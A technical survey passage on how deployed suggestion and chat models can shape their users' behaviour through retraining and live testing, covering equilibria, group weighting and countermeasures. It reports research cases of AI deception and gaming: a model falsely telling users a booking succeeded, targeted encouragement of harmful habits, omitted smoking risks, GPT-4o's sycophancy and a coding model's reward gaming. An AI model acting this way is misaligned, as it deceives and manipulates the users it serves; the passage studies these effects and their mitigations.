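Companies also have an outer loop in which they test candidate models on users and release the ones that do best. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for Copilot's next edit suggestions. After offline tests and trials by its own engineers, it runs the most promising ones on a small percentage of real requests and compares how often users accept or hide the suggestions. This loop is much slower than population-based training, and engineers can reject a candidate for reasons other than its score. Still, if a candidate's effect on its users raises its measured acceptance rate, the test can select for that effect even though no gradient rewards it.

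Whether training rewards a model for making users more accepting depends on how the company divides requests between models. If the editor chooses a model at random for each request, every user sees suggestions from both models. If the candidate makes users more willing to press Tab in general, both models then benefit equally, and the effect cancels out of the comparison. If the company instead assigns each user to one model, only the candidate benefits from the habits it creates.

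Suppose users initially accept 29% of a candidate's suggestions and 30% of the current model's. People who use only the candidate eventually become 6 percentage points more likely to accept any suggestion, and their habits close 1% of the remaining gap each day. The current model's users don't change. The candidate's average lead over the whole test would be:

| Assignment | Length of test | Candidate's measured lead |
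|---|---|---|
| By request | Any | −1.0 points |
| By user | 1 week | −0.8 points |
| By user | 4 weeks | −0.3 points |
| By user | 90 days | +1.0 point |
| By user | 1 year | +3.4 points |

The candidate wins if the company assigns models by user and runs the test for at least 39 days. If users' habits closed 10% of the gap each day, the candidate would win within a week. Microsoft's Copilot trials assigned models by user, so a model that changed habits quickly could have won them. GitHub does not say whether its percentage of requests comes from a separate group of users.

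Longer tests capture more of how users adjust to a model, as a forecast should, but they also reward the model for causing that adjustment.

Assigning each request separately to one model or the other does not cancel the effect of habits specific to one model's style. Suppose people accept up to 4 points more of a style they are used to, in proportion to how much of it they see. If 5% of each user's requests go to the candidate, familiarity adds 0.2 points to its acceptance rate and 3.8 to the current model's. The candidate would have to be more than 3.6 points better on its merits to win, however long the test lasted. The current model could therefore keep its place partly because its suggestions had accustomed users to its style. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and found none strong enough to replace its May model. The candidates may have been worse, but familiarity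 would make such a result more likely.

Companies can also choose between candidate models without giving them to users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a heart emoji. They used it to score ten successive chatbots on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in reactions during live tests. Selection on a fixed set of prompts cannot reward a candidate for changing its own users, though the predictor may carry over habits that earlier models created in users.

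### Experiments with user feedback

Most experiments on training models to influence people use simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences moved towards whatever they expected to find most satisfying. Users with certain preferences also made more predictable choices, so they were easier to serve. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many steps. They judged the recommended items by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

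| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest by users' current preferences because it had moved them towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. By users' initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where influencing users would increase reward, so the simulation shows that training can produce such influence, but not how common it is.

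Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a language model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model learned to tell users that a ticket booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In another, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else.

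Most of these behaviours exploit users' existing weaknesses without changing the users. The closest case to making people more accepting involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. In the simulation, users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Training covered only one or two exchanges, which was long enough for this influence to increase the model's reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

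Real users may be harder to mislead than simulated ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models on the reactions of simulated audiences, raises the possibility that real people would use outside knowledge to penalise fabricated claims, but leaves testing this to future work.

Han and colleagues randomly assigned real Meta users to chatbots with different amounts of training on predicted heart reactions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The most heavily trained version raised the reaction rate by 28%, from about 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. It was also more cheerful, scored lower on helpfulness, and used the word "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. The study did not measure whether the users themselves changed.

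In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The new model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the people in a small live test seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The reward and the live test both favoured a model that pleased users, but neither is evidence that the model had made users easier to please.

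The closest evidence from a deployed coding tool is Jackson and colleagues' description of how Composer avoided penalties. This was also reward gaming, with no evidence that users changed. None of these studies shows that a deployed suggestion tool has learned to make users more accepting.

A company could look for the effect by adapting Krueger and colleagues' comparison at equal accuracy. It would take several models that had won long live trials and several unselected models with the same initial acceptance rates, and give each to a random group of users for a few months. All the groups would then switch to the same new model. If the groups that had used the winning models consistently accepted more of the new model's suggestions, the trials would have been selecting for influence on users.

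### Countermeasures

The simplest safeguard is a short horizon, so that training cannot reward slow changes in users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is only a partial solution. In one of its examples, turning a user into a conspiracy theorist gives a reward of -100 in the first step and +100 in every later step, so the total is positive only over three steps or more. Clickbait has the opposite pattern. It gets a click at once but later loses the user's trust, so a short horizon favours it, while a long one can discourage it. For autocomplete, a plausible but wrong line that people accept and regret would be similar to clickbait. Shortening the horizon prevents training from rewarding a model for habits that users form slowly, but it also leaves out the later harm from such a line.

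Context swapping keeps the horizon short in the outer loop too. Krueger and colleagues rotated their models through separate copies of the environment, so that when one model improved its circumstances, the next model in that copy benefited. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, although in small populations with replacement after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

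Swapping recommenders between copies of the simulation had no significant effect on drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies growing apart, so that a recommender suited to one copy's users no longer suited the next. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) and found that swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later. Learning from varied users eventually made the recommenders more accurate, so they showed people more of what they already liked.

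An autocomplete company could swap contexts by choosing a model at random for each request, or by reassigning users at random before each trial. Random reassignment would also keep the groups similar, which the simulation did not do. But neither method would remove habits that all users share, such as familiarity with the current model's style.

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the objective instead. They call part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it could easily cause harm, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective rewards a model only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. In the recommender simulation, they scored each model as if users' preferences had stayed at their initial values or had developed under some default policy. A model could still earn reward by building loyalty, which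 they considered legitimate.

If users' habits are the delicate part of autocomplete, the company would score a new model by how people with their old habits would react to it. Reweighting an old acceptance log estimates this score. It gives the model no credit for changing people's habits, which is a weakness in a forecast but an advantage here. It also gives no credit for changing which contexts people reach. To give that credit, the company would have to predict the new contexts while holding habits fixed, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone generally cannot identify such effects over more than one step.

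Path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Some drift remained, because even random recommendations caused it. Removing the incentive to change users makes a model safe only if its side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove. An autocomplete model that accidentally made users rely on it too much would violate this condition.

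A penalty on shifts in users' preferences also covers shifts that happen by accident. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the penalty kept users' preferences much closer to their initial ones and to those they would have developed with random recommendations. It also lowered the long-term recommender's engagement score by about 30%. The method needs a model of how users choose and a standard for acceptable change, and it can penalise improvements that fall outside that standard.

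Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or risks being too cautious. For example, an objective based only on people's initial preferences can lock them into those preferences. The most cautious objective permits only behaviour that every version of the user would prefer to having no system at all, which sometimes leaves inaction as the only option.

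People can often check whether an accepted autocomplete suggestion was right, so a company could penalise the model only for a rise in the acceptance of suggestions that later fail tests or need correcting. That would discourage careless acceptance without discouraging deserved trust, although it would miss mistakes that nobody finds.

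## Whose behaviour decides where the loop settles?

In most of the examples so far, all users had the same preferences and feedback strength. Real users differ in what they prefer, how readily they follow suggestions and how much they write, but they usually share one model.

### Two groups and one model

In this example, programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks. Each single-quoted string counts as 1 and each double-quoted string as −1, so an average of 0 means half of each. Without suggestions, group A has a signal of 0.6 (80% single quotes) and group B has −0.2 (40%). Group A barely reacts to suggestions, with a feedback strength of 0.1, while group B follows them readily, with a strength of 0.7.

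If the code around the cursor does not reveal which group a programmer belongs to, the model has to give both groups the same score. Let $w_g$ be the share of logged events that come from group $g$. With squared loss, retraining fits the average behaviour in the log:

$$h_{t+1}=\sum_g w_g s_g+\Big(\sum_g w_g b_g\Big)h_t \qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{\sum_g w_g s_g}{1-\sum_g w_g b_g}$$

A separate model for group A would settle at $0.6/0.9=0.67$, and one for group B at $-0.2/0.3=-0.67$. Now suppose group B makes up 30% of the users but logs 70% of the events, because each member logs about five times as many as a member of group A. The shared model then settles at 0.08. If the company gave every person equal weight, the shared model would settle at 0.5.

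| What gets equal weight | Group B's weight | Stable score | Model's probability of single quotes | Group A's use | Group B's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each event | 70% | 0.08 | 54% | 80% | 43% |
| Each group | 50% | 0.33 | 67% | 82% | 52% |
| Each person | 30% | 0.50 | 75% | 83% | 58% |

The loop doesn't settle where either group alone would take it, because the model only has to be right on average. In the first row, the model underestimates group A's use of single quotes and overestimates group B's, and the two errors cancel in the pooled log, so retraining leaves the model unchanged.

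The shared score is also an average of the groups' separate stable scores, with weights proportional to $w_g(1-b_g)$. Group B produces 70% of the logged events, but its stable score gets only 44% of the weight because much of what its members write repeats the model's suggestions. The model also influences them more easily. If each person gets equal weight, it leads them to use single quotes 58% of the time, although they prefer double quotes.

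Sharing a model can make the loop more stable. Li, Yau and Wai (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*, prove that a shared model has a unique stable point if the groups' average sensitivity is below $\gamma/L$, even if some groups exceed that limit. They describe less sensitive users as mediators. In the quotation-mark example, a group with a feedback strength of 1.2 would never settle alone, but pooling it equally with group A would bring the average down to 0.65. Simulations in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) also support using the average, since giving participants different sensitivities barely changed accuracy or convergence when the weighted average stayed the same. But overall accuracy can hide large errors for particular groups, as the table shows.

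How quickly people react does not affect the stable score. Once the model stops changing, even groups that respond late, like those in Brown and colleagues' lending simulation, respond to the same version as everyone else. Until then, the slower groups' data reflect models that the company has already replaced.

### When the context identifies the group

Each group's share of logged events affects where the loop settles only when the model cannot tell the groups apart. If the existing code in a file revealed the programmer's group, Hardt's result about shifting frequencies would apply, and a flexible enough model's scores would settle at 0.67 and −0.67 regardless of which group logged more events.

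These scores follow Hardt's formula for feedback that varies by context, $s(x)/(1-b(x))$. Retraining multiplies group A's signal by 1.1 and group B's by 3.3, so group B's weak preference looks as strong as group A's strong one. Group B's use of single quotes falls from 40% unaided to 17% with autocomplete.

Most contexts probably only partly identify which group a user belongs to. When group A produces 90% of the events, the score settles at 0.62, close to that group's own 0.67. When group B produces 90%, it settles at −0.33, half of group B's own score. A few events from people who resist suggestions can therefore strongly affect a model that mostly serves people who follow them.

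A model can easily identify the programming language from context, so Python users' habits need not affect its suggestions in TypeScript. A new file may give it much less evidence of the programmer's experience or their employer's conventions.

### How much users differ

Ziegler and colleagues recorded the activity of 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks. The median user accepted 293 suggestions and the most active accepted 5,851, about 20 times as many. On average, 22% of the suggestions shown to a user were accepted and still mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between users.

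Experience may also affect the weights. In Dohmke and colleagues' Copilot data, acceptance rose over developers' first six months. If long-standing users and newcomers see the same number of suggestions, the long-standing users will supply more of the accepted text. None of these figures measures feedback strength, since someone may accept a suggestion that matches what they were about to type.

Choosing between models by overall acceptance rate favours heavy users in the same way. If a candidate's acceptance rate rises by 1 percentage point on 95% of suggestions and falls by 10 points on the other 5%, its overall rate still rises by 0.45 points. Ziegler and colleagues warn that relying on one overall measure can give underrepresented groups worse suggestions, and recommend checking results separately by language, location and other categories.

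### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how ghost text from GPT-4o affects Indian and American writers. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive the suggestions. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers did not tell the model to favour American content, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

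Indian participants accepted an average of 25% of the suggestions in each task, compared with 19% for Americans. Suggested text made up 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. Essays from the two countries became more alike, and a classifier was less accurate at telling them apart.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American essays on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
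| Classifier's accuracy, all essays | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier's accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The result for emails suggests that the change went beyond foods and festivals. Attributing every assisted email to an Indian writer would have been right 55% of the time, so 60% accuracy is only slightly better. Corrected grammar does not explain the convergence, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. Some content also changed: unaided essays about Diwali often described worship and other religious details, while assisted ones tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

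To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. Suggestions made Indian essays more like unaided American essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays more like unaided Indian essays by 0.12. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for convergence, because the study did not directly test whether one shift was larger. Its similarity tests also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although each essay appeared in many pairs.

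The experiment did not retrain the model, but it shows why supplying more data may not give a group more influence. If both groups saw equally many suggestions and accepted them at these rates, Indians would supply 57% of the accepted examples, but the text would still be the model's. Indian participants changed or deleted accepted text in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans, so training on the final essays would preserve more of their own style than training on the accepted suggestions.

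The study's average acceptance rate also depended heavily on the choice of weights. It was about 22% when each essay counted equally but 12.3% when each suggestion did, because writers accepted a smaller share of suggestions in essays where they saw more of them.

### People missing from the log

People whose data the company does not use have a weight of zero, even though they use the same model. GitHub's training programme excludes business and enterprise plans and individuals who opt out. If all of group A were on excluded plans, the model would settle at group B's value of −0.67. It would then give single quotes a probability of 17%, while group A still used them 77% of the time.

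Users missing from the log do not change the stable point if they resemble those who remain, but people who opt out may be less inclined to follow suggestions. Suppose everyone has a signal of 0.2, but half have a feedback strength of 0.2 and the other half 0.6. With everyone in the log, the model settles at 0.33. If the less responsive half opts out, it settles at 0.5, even though both halves have the same preferences.

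A company can give more weight to logged users who resemble the missing ones in language, country or type of work. This corrects only for differences that those characteristics capture, and individual subscribers may write nothing like the code written under a large company's internal rules. Volunteer samples can have the opposite bias. Mozannar and colleagues trained their acceptance predictor on data from consenting Microsoft employees who wrote Python, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to that of students or hobbyists.

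Users may also leave because the model serves them badly. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated two equal-sized groups that a classifier initially served about equally well. Chance differences in accuracy made slightly more people from one group leave, so the next model fitted that group less well and more of its members left. After 500 rounds, that group had almost vanished from the data.

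Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example in which the model is stable only after a whole group of users has left. In an autocomplete version of the example, 70% of users always want a phrase and 30% never do. In each round, the share of the group with the lower loss grows by a tenth of the difference in loss. If each model fits the current mix of users, the minority is gone by the sixth round. The final model predicts every remaining user's choice perfectly.

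In experiments on three tasks in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026), retraining increased language models' bias towards some preferences but reduced disparities. The experiments used controlled feedback because real preference data from deployed products were not available.

### Equal weights and personal models

Giving each user equal weight stops heavy users from dominating but reduces precision. In the two-group example, 1,000 events weighted this way are about as informative as 570 equally weighted events. Equal weight per user also does not protect a minority, since group B fares worse when users are weighted equally than when events are.

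Personalisation gives each user or group a separate loop. The AUC of Mozannar and colleagues' predictor rose only from 0.780 to 0.795 when programmers' identities were added and the same people appeared in the training and test data. The gain may be small because the predictor already used each person's recent actions, which reflect some of the differences between programmers.

A personal model also learns from writing that it has influenced. Members of group B use single quotes 17% of the time in their own loop and 43% of the time with the shared model that weights events equally, which is much closer to their unaided 40%. A penalty $\delta$ equal to the group's feedback strength $b$ can correct the model's score, because the fixed point $s/(1+\delta-b)$ is then $s$. Group B would then use single quotes 33% of the time, but the company would need a good estimate of $b$ to set the penalty.

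Small loops are noisier as well. If someone in group B logs 50 relevant choices per round, sampling error shifts each new estimate by about 5 percentage points near the stable point, and feedback raises the long-run error to about 7 points. In a small loop, a person with a feedback strength above 1 would also lose the stabilising influence of less responsive users.

A compromise is to train each model on data from similar people. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training on many devices without collecting their raw data. The method summarises each device's data in a profile and gives more weight to devices with similar profiles, so the models can range from one per cluster to one per user. In autocomplete, suggestions could make users' profiles more alike, and the method would then pool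 people whose unaided writing differs.

### Training for the worst-served group

Group-robust training tries to reduce the loss of whichever group the model serves worst. Hashimoto and colleagues do this without knowing who belongs to which group. Their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(z;\theta)-\eta)_+^2\big]$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. Examples with a loss below the cut-off $\eta$ have no effect, and those far above it count heavily. The method can therefore protect a minority that nobody has identified, but it can also give too much weight to corrupted text or deliberate sabotage.

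The researchers tested robust training on autocomplete for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They built ten simple next-word models, using ordinary or robust training and data with different proportions of the two dialects. Then 1,000 crowdworkers retyped tweets with the models' help, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then simulated how the user base would change. Robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. It slightly lowered both figures for Standard American English. Because the workers retyped assigned tweets, the test did not measure how speakers of either dialect would respond when writing for themselves.

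Repeated robust training can prevent a loop from settling. In an example from Jin and colleagues, each round of training gives extra weight to the group with the higher loss. The resulting model attracts more of that group and drives away the other, so the next round favours the other group. The model's parameter alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

Their alternatives respond more gradually. One adds a penalty based on each group's squared loss:

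$$\sum_g p_g\ell_g+\rho\sum_g p_g\ell_g^2$$

Here $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data, $\ell_g$ is its average loss and $\rho$ sets the strength of the correction. Another version squares each example's loss and needs no group labels. A third increases a group's weight according to its loss in the previous round.

The convergence proof for these methods requires weaker feedback than the proof for ordinary retraining. With $L=\gamma$, $\rho=1$ and a largest possible loss of 1, the limit on sensitivity in Brown and colleagues' theorem falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for the penalties and 0.33 for the reweighting. Above these limits the methods may still converge, but this is not guaranteed. In simulations with synthetic data, credit records and handwritten digits, stronger corrections produced smaller gaps between groups, but some runs with a small neural network remained unstable.

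A model's influence on people can also reduce inequality. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) shows that a policymaker who can steer a population can satisfy several definitions of group fairness that conflict when the population is fixed. This is attractive when steering helps disadvantaged people gain skills or income. In autocomplete, making Indian and American writers more alike could equalise the model's errors between the two groups while erasing differences that the writers value. To detect this, a company would have to compare each group's assisted writing with its unaided writing, as well as the groups' losses.

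## What happens when several assistants learn from the same users and text?

In the last section, several groups of users shared one model. People may also use several assistants at once, such as a phone keyboard, an email program and a code editor. Each developer then retrains on behaviour that other companies' models helped shape.

### How one product reaches another's data

A private acceptance log covers only one company's suggestions, but the code around the cursor may include lines that a colleague accepted from a different tool. Users also keep their habits when they switch products. If someone learned a naming convention from one editor, the next editor's log will record it as their own preference.

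Any model developer can collect public code and text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) compared the documented training data of well-known language models and found large overlaps. For example, GPT, Llama and PaLM models had all used Wikipedia and collections of books. Developers have published much less detail since 2023, so the current overlap is uncertain. Shared public data also affects companies that do not train on acceptances. JetBrains trained Mellum mostly on public code, so programmers who accept Copilot's suggestions and publish the result can influence later versions of Mellum.

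### Equilibria with several developers

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to $n$ developers. Developer $i$ releases model $\theta_i$ and receives data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$ that depends on everyone's models. The developers may all see the same data, as when several navigation apps observe traffic that their advice helped to cause. Public code resembles this case. They may also see different data, as when students tailor their applications to each of several universities, and private logs are closer to this.

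In a performatively stable equilibrium, every model is the best fit to the data that all the models together induce. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could lower its own performative risk by releasing a different model while the others kept theirs. The gradient of developer $i$'s performative risk has two parts:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathrm{PR}_i = P_i + Q_i$$

$P_i$ is the change in loss on fixed data, and $Q_i$ is the change caused by shifts in the data. If losses are convex and parameters are unconstrained, then for every developer $P_i=0$ at a stable equilibrium and $P_i+Q_i=0$ at a Nash equilibrium.

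Suppose that in the email example, two assistants each have an influence of 0.1 on how often people write "Kind regards", instead of one assistant with an influence of 0.2. Retraining still settles at $\theta=0.25$. If each company knew how people responded and chose its best model given the other's, both would settle at 0.286. A single company that owned both assistants would choose 0.333, as before.

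| Outcome | $\theta$ | Each model's performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.286 | 0.1847 |
| One owner of both | 0.333 | 0.1833 |

In this case, competition weakens the incentive to steer people, because neither company counts the benefit that its steering brings to the other's predictions. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of equilibrium compare with the best joint outcome in general.

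Their convergence condition resembles the 2020 one. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the sensitivity of developer $i$'s data to all the models' parameters taken together, and let $L_i$ and $\gamma_i$ describe the smoothness and curvature of its loss. If each loss depends only on that developer's own model and data, retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium when

$$\rho=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{L_i\varepsilon_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2}<1$$

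and each round shrinks the distance to it by at least the factor $\rho$. Finding a Nash equilibrium requires stricter conditions, as finding the performative optimum does with a single model.

### Two assistants that are stable alone

Suppose two companies observe the same behaviour, which depends on both of their scores. Each refits its model to

$$s+0.4h_1+0.4h_2$$

A single assistant's score would settle at $s/(1-0.4)$, or about $1.67s$, by the single-model formula. With both assistants, the models are identical after one round, and each later round turns a score of $h$ into $s+0.8h$. From a neutral start, the scores are $s$, $1.8s$, $2.44s$, rising towards $s/(1-0.8)=5s$. The table also shows the result if each assistant has a feedback strength of 0.6. Its percentages are for people who choose phrasing A 60% of the time unaided ($s=0.4$ in log-odds).

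| Feedback from each assistant | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $1.67s$ (66% choose A) | $5s$ (88% choose A) |
| 0.6 | $2.5s$ (73% choose A) | grows without limit |

Either assistant would be stable alone with a feedback strength of 0.6, but together they have a feedback strength of 1.2, so each change in the scores is 20% larger than the one before.

The general condition gives the same threshold. With squared loss and a feedback strength of 0.4, each company's data have a sensitivity of $0.4\sqrt2$ to the pair of scores, so $\rho$ is 0.8. At a strength of 0.6, $\rho$ is 1.2. Hardt proves that, for linear responses like these, the loop converges from every start if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix, in absolute value, is below 1. With $n$ assistants of equal strength $b$, that eigenvalue is $nb$, so ten assistants with a feedback strength of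 only 0.1 each would be at the threshold.

A company that measures only its own influence would underestimate the stable score. If it hid its suggestions at random, it would correctly find a feedback strength of 0.4. If it also knew $s$ from text written before either product existed, it would predict a stable score of $1.67s$, a third of the true value.

The first company would not find the mistake by repeating the experiment after the loop has settled. People who no longer see its suggestions still see the second company's, so their average is $s+0.4\times5s=3s$. The first company would conclude that 77% of people choose A unaided, when only 60% do. Its numbers would appear consistent, because $3s/(1-0.4)=5s$.

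A company that compares two of its own models side by side faces the same problem. The rival affects both groups equally, so the comparison cancels out its influence along with any outside drift. Hardt's formula for successive models does better if both companies retrain at the same pace. The first three scores are 0, $s$ and $1.8s$, so the second increase is 0.8 times the first, and the formula gives the correct limit of $5s$. If the rival retrains on a different schedule, the ratio will generally be wrong.

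One company can still stabilise both loops by adding a penalty $\delta$ to its training. If each loop has a feedback strength of 0.6, a penalty above 0.5 is enough when only one company adds it, or above 0.2 when both do. But a company that has measured only its own loop's feedback strength would see no need for a penalty.

All of this assumes that a second assistant adds influence. If each person uses only one assistant and the companies split the users equally, the average behaviour is $s+0.2h_1+0.2h_2$, and both models settle at $1.67s$, as a single assistant would. The $5s$ example is more relevant to someone whose editor, chatbot and coding agent all favour the same library.

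### Oscillation and chaos

When people react against predictions, several models can overshoot together. If two assistants each have a feedback strength of −0.6, either would settle alone, but together their scores run $s$, $-0.2s$, $1.24s$, $-0.49s$, with each swing 20% larger than the last.

Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that such loops can also become chaotic. In their model, every developer predicts the same outcome, and each prediction pushes the outcome the other way. Each round, the developers adjust their models' weights by a limited step instead of retraining fully, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. For a fixed set of developers, small enough steps lead to the stable point under some technical conditions, and that point is also performatively optimal in this setting.

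For any fixed step size, however, chaos can appear once the developers' combined influence is large enough. Some pairs of starting points then produce paths that forever alternate between coming arbitrarily close and separating. If developers keep entering the market with the same step size, their combined influence will eventually cross the threshold, however small that step size is. A simulation became chaotic with a combined influence of 14, and remained so when developers worked from noisy samples.

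That influence is far stronger than any the writing experiments indicate. Suggestions in those experiments mostly reinforced themselves, and if such feedback is too strong, the loop diverges without oscillating. Smaller steps slow the divergence but don't stop it.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result on randomly chosen models to settings with several developers, using essentially the same proof. Both results require no-regret training instead of a limit on the models' influence.

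### When users' choices make a model worse

Ferbach and colleagues proved that when user preferences are fixed, retraining a single model on the outputs users pick raises its average reward. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) ask whether this picking, which they call "curation", still raises reward when two models also train on each other's outputs. If both training sets contain enough real data, the pair converges to a unique stable point. They then ask whether giving a model more curated data improves its score at that point.

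The outcome depends on whether curated data push a model's parameters in the direction that would most improve its score. They normally do when the model is isolated. With two models, a change in one also affects the other, which in turn affects the first and may push it in a different direction.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with two models in which a helpful push lowers the final score. Retraining would not reach the fixed point there, because each pass through the two models multiplies some errors by about 1.64. But a helpful push can also lower the score when retraining converges. Suppose users' picks make an assistant's text one unit clearer and two units less formal. A second assistant learns from that text, and for every unit of either quality it reproduces 0.5 units of that quality and 0.4 of the other. The first assistant then copies the second and adds the effect of its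 users' picks again. After many rounds, its text is 3.3 units less clear, because the loss of formality reduces clarity each round and these reductions add up to more than the gain from the picks.

Conflicting preferences are a simpler reason. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool colours. Each training set was half real pictures and half curated ones. They then gave the warm model 2,000 extra curated pictures per round. This improved its score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it when the share was larger. In that case, users with the opposite taste had chosen some of the "curated" pictures. When the models depended heavily on each other, neither produced many pictures its users liked, and extra curation made little difference.

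Standard evaluations can miss such interactions. In another test, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other's task. Each model's score barely changed on its own task but improved on the other's inputs. An autocomplete company that tested its model only on Python might overlook what the model had learned from a rival's TypeScript users.

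In their October 2026 paper on co-evolving preferences, Wei and colleagues cite this work as showing that benign curation may backfire when models interact. The evidence supports that cautious wording, since extra curation still helped in several of the settings. The experiments also used simulated preferences, and no one has run an equivalent test with competing autocomplete products.

### Does competition preserve variety?

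Suppose two companies have different users, whose log-odds of preferring A are 0.6 at one company and 0.2 at the other. Each company trains only on its own log, with a feedback strength of 0.4. Each may also influence the other's users, through shared files or habits that users bring with them.

| Rival's influence | First model's probability of A | Second model's probability of A | Gap in log-odds |
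|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 58% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 78% | 68% | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 86% | 0.40 |

The rival's influence makes the models more alike but exaggerates the preference that both groups share. If the groups preferred opposite phrasings, with log-odds of 0.4 and −0.4, the same influence would reduce the exaggeration in both models. Separate models would settle at 0.67 and −0.67, but with a cross-influence of 0.4 they would settle at exactly the users' own preferences, 0.4 and −0.4.

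Differences in objectives also affect the outcome. A model that its developer never retrains adds to its rival's signal, not to the rival's feedback. If such a model had a fixed score of −1 and an influence of 0.4, a rival whose users had a signal of 0.4 would settle at zero, with no preference.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study larger networks in which every model has its own fixed source of real data. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of synthetic to real data in each training set. If models influence one another symmetrically and fit their training data perfectly, the variance between their outputs is at most

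$$\frac{1}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2}$$

times the variance between their real data sources. The number $\mu_2$ measures how well connected the network is. If all the models draw on one common pool, it is 1, so when half of every training set is synthetic ($\lambda=1$), the variance falls to a quarter. If two clusters of models rarely exchange data, $\mu_2$ is close to zero and the clusters can stay different.

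In experiments with four image generators, each had real pictures from a different set of classes. More synthetic data or denser connections between the generators generally made their outputs more alike. Generators retrained in isolation were an exception, but their outputs differed because of instability rather than useful variety.

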